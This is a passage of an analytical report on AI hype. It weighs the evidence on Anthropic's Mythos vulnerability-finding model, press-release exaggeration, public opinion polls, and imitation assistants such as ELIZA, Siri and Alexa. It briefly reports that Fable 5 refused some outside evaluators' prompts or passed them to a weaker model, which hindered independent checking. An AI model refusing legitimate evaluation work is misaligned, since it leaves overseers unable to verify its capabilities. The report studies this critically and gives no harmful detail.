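Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objected in April that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. A count of reported flaws means little without that rate. If 9,000 of 10,000 reported flaws are imaginary, someone has to check all 10,000 to find the real ones. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, found neither a false-positive rate nor a count of unknown flaws in the 244-page technical document on Mythos. The figure of "thousands" of flaws came from Anthropic's announcement and another blog post.

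Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* added that the claim rested on only 198 manual reviews. The small number weakens the claim less than it seems to. If experts check 198 findings chosen at random and confirm 90%, the true share is probably between about 86% and 94%, however many thousands remain. How Anthropic chose the 198 matters more than the number, because a sample of the most promising findings would give too high a rate.

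In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2. He points out that some of the same people ran the GPT-2 and Mythos campaigns, and that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos announcement. The repetition is a fair reason for suspicion. The valuation is weaker evidence, because growing sales could also have raised it. The release of Fable 5 in June did not contradict Anthropic's statement in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had written on May 22, 18 days before the release, that no company had safeguards strong enough for it.

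Other critics doubted that Mythos was much of an advance. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, thought that in some early tests Mythos looked like an existing Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, tuned for a few benchmarks. In their September essay, Gebru and Bender were similarly suspicious of AI companies' claims about hacking in general.

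### Outside tests and repaired software

The British laboratory was the AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell Anthropic's products. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

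AISI's test networks had no staff or security software defending them, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. But a model tuned only for a few published benchmarks would not be expected to do so well on a government laboratory's simulation. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in three of ten.

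These tests measured attacks, but Schneier's objection was about finding flaws. Results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are better evidence on that point. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated as serious. With Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single later release. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. But the flaws were probably real, since developers have little reason to spend time fixing imaginary ones.

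The Mozilla figure appears in Anthropic's progress report from May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), along with others that deserve more caution. The company reported that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, but partners with early access have reasons to report favorably. It also cited two academic benchmarks on which Mythos came first, both developed with Anthropic's support.

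The same report supplied some of the error rates Khlaaf had wanted. Mythos had marked 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% real, but only 62.4% both real and serious. If the rest were similar, the 6,202 would include about 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" therefore seems to have been right, although readers in April had no way to check it and the model rated too many flaws as serious.

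### One developer's experience

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes receiving a Mythos report in May with five "confirmed" security flaws. His team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, of low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had.

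Curl is an unusually hard test. Its developers had used other AI tools to find and fix between two and three hundred bugs in the previous eight to ten months, so few easy ones remained. Stenberg acknowledged this and said Mythos might do better elsewhere. His evidence counts against the idea that Mythos was far ahead of every other tool. But it also supports Anthropic's broader point about AI, because the other tools had found perhaps a dozen confirmed security flaws in a very carefully checked program.

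### How many flaws got fixed

The low number of repairs became the figure critics cited most. Anthropic's count for November 2, 2026 covered open-source flaws found by Mythos and the company's other models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
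| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reported an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck that found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. The 217 are about 0.6% of the models' 37,966 findings, but most of those findings were still waiting for human review, and maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the analysis with Anthropic's own page and noted that the 629 fixes listed there include some from maintainers who never replied to the report. On that count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its own products at the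 end of its analysis, so it has a commercial interest as well.

Many of the reports were recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the public ledger grew by 4,613 entries between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The low repair rate therefore reflects the volunteers' limited time as much as the model's performance.

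The quality of the reports is a better ground for criticism. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for real flaws includes flaws that others had already reported and ones that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. By November the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates. By then, Stenberg's team had assessed 25 of 34 further reports on curl and decided that 19 were not security flaws. The other six (24%) were minor. Outside firms and maintainers may apply different standards, and curl has few easy flaws left, but those reasons probably don't explain the whole gap between 94% and 24%.

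VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the warning, because Anthropic was reporting the flaws so that maintainers could fix them before attackers found them. The number would also be low if that effort succeeded.

### Costly signals

Evidence that Mythos was powerful does not settle whether Anthropic sincerely feared it, since a company could exaggerate the danger of a model that really is impressive. Outsiders can't read executives' minds, but they can look for the costly signals that CSET describes between governments, which a bluffer could not afford. For a company, an act is good evidence of sincerity when:

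*cost to a sincere company < gain from the act < cost to a company that is only advertising*

Suppose that delaying a model would lose a company $2 billion in sales. Only a company that believes its own warning would also expect the delay to save it $1.5 billion in lawsuits and lost trust after a disaster.

| | Sincere company | Company that is only advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of delay | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
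| Publicity worth $1 billion | Delays | Releases |
| Publicity worth $3 billion | Delays | Delays |

When the publicity is worth $1 billion, only the sincere company waits, so outsiders can infer from a delay that the company is sincere. At $3 billion, the insincere company also waits, and outsiders can no longer use the delay to distinguish the two.

Holding back Mythos is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. The company gave up sales, and in April 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) put the loss in the billions. But the delay lasted only nine weeks, and Anthropic continued to sell its other models. It may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. Publicity could also offset lost sales, since a 1% rise in the value of a $400 billion company is worth $4 billion to its owners.

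The gifts are weaker evidence. Free use of a model costs its maker less than the advertised price, and it introduces large companies to a product they may later pay for. Anthropic had already announced what participants would pay once the credits ran out. The $4 million in donations was actual money, not credits, but it was a tiny amount for a company of Anthropic's size.

The safeguards on Fable 5 are more persuasive, because they made a commercial product less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5, it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. A company interested only in publicity would have preferred safeguards that customers rarely noticed. But the refusals also made it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims about the model.

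A company that was only advertising would also avoid risking embarrassment. If Mythos had been ordinary, AISI's tests could have revealed that within days. Anthropic also publishes a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and it changes if even one letter of the text changes. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can check that the description matches the hash. This prevents the company from swapping a weak finding for a better one, though a match doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

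Anthropic could have sent a stronger signal by announcing in advance which tests the safeguards had to pass and letting an outside body judge the results. A sincere company would have lost little by doing this, but one that wanted to choose its own launch date would have refused. Anthropic could also have published its false-positive rate in April, when attention was highest, instead of in May.

### Sincere, true and profitable

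A warning can be both honest and good for business, though the argument over Mythos often assumes it must be one or the other. A locksmith who says that the locks on a street are easy to pick may be sincere and correct, and may also profit by selling new ones. Platformer describes Project Glasswing as a possible example of Anthropic's founding idea, that a company concerned with safety should encounter the most dangerous capabilities first and work on reducing the risk. Even if Anthropic sincerely believes this, it still needs money to stay at the frontier, so it has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same announcement.

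That makes it useful to listen to people who gain less from the alarm. On the day of the announcement, Willison, an independent programmer, argued in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the restriction was justified. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. These sources may still have motives to warn, since warnings can bring fame, and a laboratory such as AISI would find it harder to justify its budget if AI were harmless. But none of them needs people to believe that Anthropic's model in particular is the best.

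Stenberg had good reason to play down the danger, because false alarms were taking up his team's time. Yet in the blog post where he dismissed the Mythos hype as marketing, he also warned that "anyone with time and some experimental spirits" could now find security problems with AI. He advised other projects to scan their code before attackers did.

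## How marketing and news coverage shape public belief

Few people read the technical documents that AI companies publish. Most learn about a new result from a news story, whose writer may have relied on a press release summarising a paper. Each writer can exaggerate a little, though two social media posts were enough to exaggerate the result in the Erdős announcement of October 2025.

### Where exaggeration enters

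*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), the study of British health press releases mentioned earlier, provides the best measurements of this process. It compared releases from 20 leading universities in 2011, and 668 news stories, with the original papers. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or went further in applying animal or cell research to people. For example, if a paper reported only that stressed people drank more wine, a story saying that wine causes stress was an exaggeration.

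| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it after an exaggerated release | News stories containing it after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, the odds that a news story did too were about four to one. After other releases, the odds were about one to five, a twentyfold difference. Multiplying these rates by the number of stories suggests that between 70% and 86% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that also exaggerated. Journalists added some exaggeration, but they mostly repeated what universities had sent them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*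 that scientists share the responsibility because they approve these releases.

The 2014 study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, since press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same striking result. It also measured exaggeration against the original papers, so it missed any exaggeration in the papers themselves.

Caution in press releases did not seem to reduce the universities' news coverage, just as exaggeration did little to increase it. Releases that added a caveat to a causal claim produced news 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one, though few releases had caveats. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that overstated causal claims became less common after the first study. Press offices may have responded to that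 study, although other changes in the same years could also explain the decline.

The percentages may not apply to AI, where the same company often writes the paper, the announcement and the chief executive's posts. Journalists then have no independent account to compare with the company's. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined 760 articles about AI from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. They did not check the articles against the underlying research, so they could not measure how far industry's account was exaggerated.

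### Thirty years of one newspaper

News coverage of AI was mostly hopeful long before chatbots. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs mentioning AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs for optimism and mark particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage shrank after the AI winter that began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and grew rapidly from 2009.

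The fears changed more than the overall tone. Complaints that AI was making too little progress became rarer, while the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. That increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if at least one of the three raters saw it. When they checked this rule for concerns about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it flagged did not express that concern.

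Fast and Horvitz measured how hopeful one newspaper's coverage was, which does not show whether the articles were accurate or whether readers believed them. The tone has probably changed since then. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites research that found coverage increased and became more negative after ChatGPT appeared.

### What the "AI" label does

Labeling a product as AI can discourage customers, although companies that advertise this way seem to assume it attracts them. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) tested the label's effect on more than 1,000 American adults. In one experiment, everyone read the same description of a television, but only some versions mentioned artificial intelligence. People who read those versions said they were less likely to buy the television. The label reduced willingness to buy more for products that people considered risky, such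 as medical devices, and the researchers traced the effect to lower emotional trust. They measured what people said they would buy, which can differ from what people do buy.

Labels can also increase trust. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise the guess. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they thought the same advice came from other people.

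The two results are compatible, since someone can trust a computer to estimate a number and still not want one making decisions in an expensive television. "Algorithm" may also sound less threatening than "AI". But shoppers don't reward the "AI" label the way investors rewarded talk about AI in Li's study of American companies.

### Believing that AI is helping

People expect to perform better when they think an AI is helping them, even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles in two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. They told participants that an AI was adapting the system to support them, but there was no AI and the puzzles were always equally difficult. Participants expected to do better with the supposed support, and after finishing they still thought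 it had improved their performance. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though this doesn't prove that confidence helped, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to be confident.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations by telling some participants that an AI would make them worse at distinguishing letters, though again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well with it whatever they had been told, and on average they did slightly better when they thought it was running. A second experiment confirmed that the negative description did not change expectations. One discouraging description may have little effect on people who have heard for years that AI is powerful.

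These experiments are a reason for caution about any product trial that asks users how much AI helped. The British civil servants who estimated how much time Copilot saved them knew they were using it. A better trial would give some people a sham assistant, as medical researchers give some patients a sugar pill.

### Knowing less and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which usually found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Most people guess the reverse. When researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

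In one of them, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer went with a reliance rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would typically rate their reliance half a point below one with 10. But the link between knowledge and attitudes is often weak. The test results account for about 5% of the differences between students. By the same calculation, knowledge of AI accounts for about 10% of the differences in a representative sample of 1,006 American adults, but only 0.5% in another sample of 1,000.

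The link between knowledge and enthusiasm also depends on the task. In the last study, with 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour, but less keen on it for other tasks. Tully and colleagues attribute the main result to wonder. A program that predicts which jokes people will find funny, for example, seems magical to someone who doesn't know how it works.

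In the sample of 1,000, people who knew less about AI were slightly more interested in using it, even though they considered it less capable and feared it more. A company could therefore attract such customers by making a product seem marvellous, without convincing them that it works especially well.

None of the seven studies taught people about AI and then observed whether they used it less, so something else may explain the link. In a comparison of 27 countries, the link shrank by about 40% once the researchers allowed for differences in income, education and life expectancy. Much of the data also dates from when chatbots were new, and people may be less amazed by them now.

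The publicity for this research illustrates the problem the health studies measured. The headline of a press release by Stone, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, presents a statistical association as a cause. But the paper's abstract also makes a causal claim, that the link "occurs because" people who know less find AI magical, so comparing the press release with the paper might reveal no exaggeration. Claims can also become more modest before publication. An earlier abstract, listed under Longoni, *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, suggested that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI" could help adoption. The published abstract omits this suggestion.

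### What Americans believed in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, most Americans could judge AI partly from their own experience. A poll in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

Experience with AI did not make Americans enthusiastic about it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an independent polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost the same as a year earlier. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October index, based on more than 7,300 adults, that rated feeling about AI at 42 out of 100. People expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

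None of these polls shows whether people overestimate AI, because someone may dread it for being too powerful or for being unreliable. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using Anthropic surveys from August 2026 in which US adults and the company's own staff answered mostly the same questions. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about the future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows similar gaps between the public and AI experts.

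| Question | US adults | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% of Anthropic staff |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average (workers) | 75% on average (Anthropic staff) |
| Does AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less? | 26% yes (those who use AI at work) | 59% of Anthropic staff |
| How many adults will use an AI companion daily by 2040? | 20% | 30% (AI experts) |
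| Will AI be good for jobs? | 23% yes | 73% of AI experts |

Some of these answers can differ without either group being wrong. Nurses and builders can't hand over as much of their work to AI as programmers can, so a lower average for all American workers is reasonable. But the right answer to the question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't depend on who is asked, and the public was probably too cautious. AI was already settling famous open problems in mathematics by the autumn of 2026, although experiments in biology or physics may take longer.

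It is less clear that the public underestimates AI's effect on the economy. According to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Anthropic's economists put each person's answers into a model of the American economy. The public's median answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, about twice the usual American rate, while the staff's implied 17.1%.

People can also judge AI capable of a task without wanting it to do it. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans. oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research and 44% thought so for service and support. Even where people rated AI highly, nearly half wanted none of it in their own work. Whether the 75% overestimated AI depends on what they meant by research, since AI is much better at finding and summarising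 documents than at running a laboratory.

### Marketing or experience

Sacher and colleagues think the forecasts of Anthropic's staff and the public differ mainly because the two groups have different experience of AI. The staff use it every day and may have used models the public has never seen. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, so the groups seem to reason about jobs in much the same way.

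But staff differ from the public in other ways. They chose to work at an AI company, many have a financial interest in its success, and they regularly hear their employer's arguments. The survey can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of believing in the company. The public sample also has weaknesses. It came from a panel of people who had signed up to take online surveys, and the researchers left out the 12% to 21% who answered "don't know" to a question.

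People who use AI can also misjudge it. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work. The typical estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Tools improved greatly in that year, so much of the increase may be real. But a preliminary look at people's public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

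The clearest sign that news matters comes from a repeat of the Anthropic survey. The pollsters put the same questions to another 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24, 2026, according to the Korean summary, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof earlier that month. Nobody asked people why they had changed their minds, so the proof may not be the reason. But few people could have learned about progress on such problems by using a chatbot at work. If the announcement did change their minds, it moved them in the direction the evidence supported.

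## Voice assistants and other imitations as substitutes for real advances

If customers already credit a product with more intelligence than it has, its maker may see little reason to build the real thing. Hype could delay AGI this way if companies sold imitation systems instead of working on the capabilities that those systems fake. The argument has four steps:

1. Buyers cannot tell an imitation from the real thing, or they can tell and do not mind.
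2. An imitation costs less to build.
3. Companies put their money into what sells.
4. Therefore companies build imitations, and real advances come later than they otherwise would.

The conclusion also depends on nobody else funding the real advance in the meantime. If Apple settles for a scripted assistant while Google does the research, Apple falls behind, but AGI may arrive just as soon.

### When an imitation pays

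A company that cares only about profit will prefer the imitation when:

*extra cost of the real thing > chance that users notice × revenue lost if they do*

Suppose a voice assistant would bring in $2 billion if people were happy with it, and nothing if they noticed it was a fake and gave up on it. A scripted version costs $100 million to build, while one that can really follow a conversation costs $900 million.

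| Situation | Expected profit from the script | Expected profit from the real assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that users notice | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 70% chance that users notice | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 70% chance that users notice, and the research fails half the time | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 30% chance that users notice, but the company can rent a finished model and build the real assistant for $300 million | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

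If the research is certain to work, the script is worth choosing only while the chance of users noticing is below 40%, but that threshold rises to 90% if the research fails half the time. So companies may choose imitations more because nobody knows how to build the alternative than because customers are gullible. Once another company has solved the hard part and sells access to it, the script loses most of its advantage.

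### ELIZA

The best-known early imitation was ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English and was never a commercial product. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in 1966. In its most famous version, it played a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose the role because, as Bender points out, such a therapist needs hardly any knowledge of the world.

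ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. The highest-ranked keyword led to a template that split the sentence into pieces, and a second template put some of the pieces into a reply. If a person typed "It seems that you hate me", the program copied the words between "you" and "me" into the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" The made-up sentence "You zorb me" would have produced "What makes you think I zorb you?", because the program copied the verb without using its meaning.

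Other rules responded to a single word. If someone complained that everybody laughed at them, the word "everybody" could trigger the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?", which is Bender's other example. If they answered "My brother", the program could ask to hear more about their family. When it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark that had contained the word "my". Returning to earlier remarks made it seem to remember the conversation as a good therapist would.

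Weizenbaum expected people to stop believing that his program ELIZA understood them once they knew the rules it followed. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists hoped it could bring therapy to more people. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies look human is now called the "ELIZA effect".

These stories support the premise that buyers cannot tell or do not mind, but they are anecdotes about a handful of people, none of whom had to pay. They also don't show whether imitation holds back research. Language research at MIT continued after ELIZA, and within a few years Winograd had built SHRDLU there. SHRDLU was also narrow and fragile, but unlike ELIZA it kept track of the things it talked about, which were blocks.

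### How Siri and Alexa worked

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, grew out of military research. In 2003 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme to build an office assistant that would learn from its user and help organise meetings, messages and documents. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the main project, which employed hundreds of researchers and cost roughly $150 million over five years. In 2007 SRI set up a company to commercialise some of the ideas. Apple bought it in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the following year.

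Before large language models (LLMs), Siri and Amazon's Alexa both handled a request in roughly four steps. Speech recognition turned the sound into text. A second program matched the text to one of a fixed list of "intents", such as playing a song or setting a timer, and picked out the details, such as the timer's length. Ordinary code then carried out the request. The assistant spoke a reply that someone had written in advance, with the details filled in. If a request matched no intent, the assistant ran a web search or apologized.

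Much of the technology in voice assistants was real AI. Recognising speech in a noisy kitchen is hard, and the programs that did it had learned from huge numbers of recordings. The imitation was in the personality and jokes, which suggested that the assistant could follow a conversation. But in 2017 the engineer Trevelyan, who had led a team developing sheep-shearing robots, objected to companies describing Siri and Alexa as AI when dictation software had been improving steadily for 20 years.

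The design was also difficult to extend. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer who worked on Siri, told The New York Times in 2023 that adding some new phrases meant rebuilding its whole database, which could take up to six weeks. He saw no way for that version of Siri to become a creative assistant like ChatGPT. Still, a company that has spent a decade adding to a list of intents may be reluctant to abandon it.

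### What users made of them

In *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"* (2016), Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen studied the gap between what people expected of voice assistants and what they got. They interviewed 14 regular users of Siri or a competitor. Most kept to simple tasks, such as setting reminders and checking the weather, often when their hands were busy. They had learned to speak in keywords. They were reluctant to trust the assistant with anything complicated or sensitive, such as sending a message, which might go to the wrong person.

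Users often began by playing with the assistant, and its scripted jokes led some of them to expect more than it could do. People with more technical knowledge understood its limits better and were more patient when it failed. Others had little way to find out what it could do, because a voice interface doesn't show a list of options.

Fourteen interviews cannot show how common any of this was, and people who had already given up were not in the sample. Still, these users could tell that the assistant did not understand them, and this bothered them a good deal when they wanted a conversation but not when they wanted a reminder. The substitution argument treats noticing the lack of understanding and minding it as the same thing.

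### Alexa's losses

Amazon had a similar result at a far larger scale. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report from 2024, describes Amazon's plan to sell Echo speakers cheaply and earn money when owners shopped by voice. Customers mostly set alarms and checked the weather instead. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior employee said.

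According to internal documents, Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That total includes Alexa, Kindles, video doorbells and a home robot, so Alexa's share is unknown. An Amazon spokeswoman replied that the division had built several profitable businesses and that customers used hundreds of millions of its devices.

The losses don't fit well with the premise that companies fund what sells. Echo speakers sold extremely well, but at or below cost, and Amazon kept paying because of "downstream impact", its internal estimate of what customers would spend elsewhere at Amazon after buying a device. If someone bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Amazon Prime, the Echo and Fire TV teams could each claim part of the same subscription. Some of the people involved said that the devices team presented the top of the estimated range to senior managers,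 so Amazon's own executives may have been the people most misled about Alexa's value.

Alexa's losses became an obstacle to improving it when Andy Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, set out to cut costs. Fortune (2022) noted that a better Alexa would probably need more money and staff just as Jassy was looking for savings. This is the best evidence in Alexa's history that an imitation can delay a real advance. But the argument was that a company would lose interest in improving a profitable imitation, whereas Alexa lost so much money that improvement was hard to pay for.

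Within weeks of its release at the end of 2022, ChatGPT had changed how people judged voice assistants. It gained a million users in five days, even though many of them must already have had a voice assistant on their phones. Microsoft's Satya Nadella soon described the older assistants, including his own company's Cortana, as "dumb as a rock". Most users would probably have agreed, although Nadella was promoting a chatbot that competed with those assistants.

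Amazon then began to rebuild Alexa. By June 2024 it had told Fortune that it was working to bring generative AI to the more than half a billion Alexa devices in people's homes (Daniel, 2024). But a member of the team told the Journal, "The technology isn't there, but they have a deadline". In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which runs on language models including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

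### Apple advertises a Siri it has not finished

Apple tried to sell the improved assistant before building it. In June 2024 it previewed a Siri that would draw on personal information in a user's messages and calendar and take actions inside apps. It advertised these abilities when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In one commercial, an actor asks Siri to name a man she had met at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri answers at once.

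Apple's new Siri technology was then a "barely working prototype", Bloomberg reported, according to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*. In March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features and withdrew the advertising. A customer sued on March 19, and other buyers followed. They said they would have paid less for the phone, or not bought it, had they known. Apple's lawyers answered that the delay of just two features could not support such "sweeping claims" (MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025)).

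In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting fault, to settle a consumer lawsuit over Siri. *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* (The Next Web) reports that about 36 million owners are eligible for between $25 and $95 per device. The fund can pay those amounts only if most eligible owners never file a claim. Split among all 36 million, it would come to about $7 each before lawyers' fees, for phones that cost more than $800 according to *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). The judge gave preliminary approval in July and set the final hearing for February 24, 2027 (MacRumors, 2026).

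Shareholders are also suing, and their case depends more directly on what Apple knew. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. 9to5Mac quotes the company's argument that there was "no proof it knew" in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected. That is a reasonable defence of the June preview, which was a forecast, but a weaker defence of the autumn advertising if Bloomberg was right about the prototype, because by then Apple was using the features to sell phones.

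The finished product arrived more than two years after the first preview. Apple announced in January 2026 that the new Siri would rely on Google's Gemini models (Information Age (2026)), presented "Siri AI" in June, and released it on September 14. It delayed the release on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and blames competition rules in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Siri AI could answer complex questions in early testing. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after using it for a month.

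Apple also had a chance to ship the old Siri with new abilities added instead of rebuilding it. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, told journalists that Apple had this version working that year. The company judged that it fell short, "tore it to the ground" and started again, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. Rockwell had an obvious reason to present a delay as high standards. But Apple did scrap the patched version while customers were suing over the wait, when the substitution argument would lead us to expect Apple to ship it.

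Buyers' behaviour fits the argument better. It was public knowledge by March 2025 that the advertised Siri did not exist, yet strong iPhone sales were still helping to push Apple's shares towards record levels in mid-2026 (Fortune, 2026). People seem to have bought the phone for other reasons. Apple had little revenue to lose that year from a poor assistant, so it was probably more worried about losing customers later to companies with better ones. A rule that counts only the current year's sales does not account for that worry.

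### People behind the software

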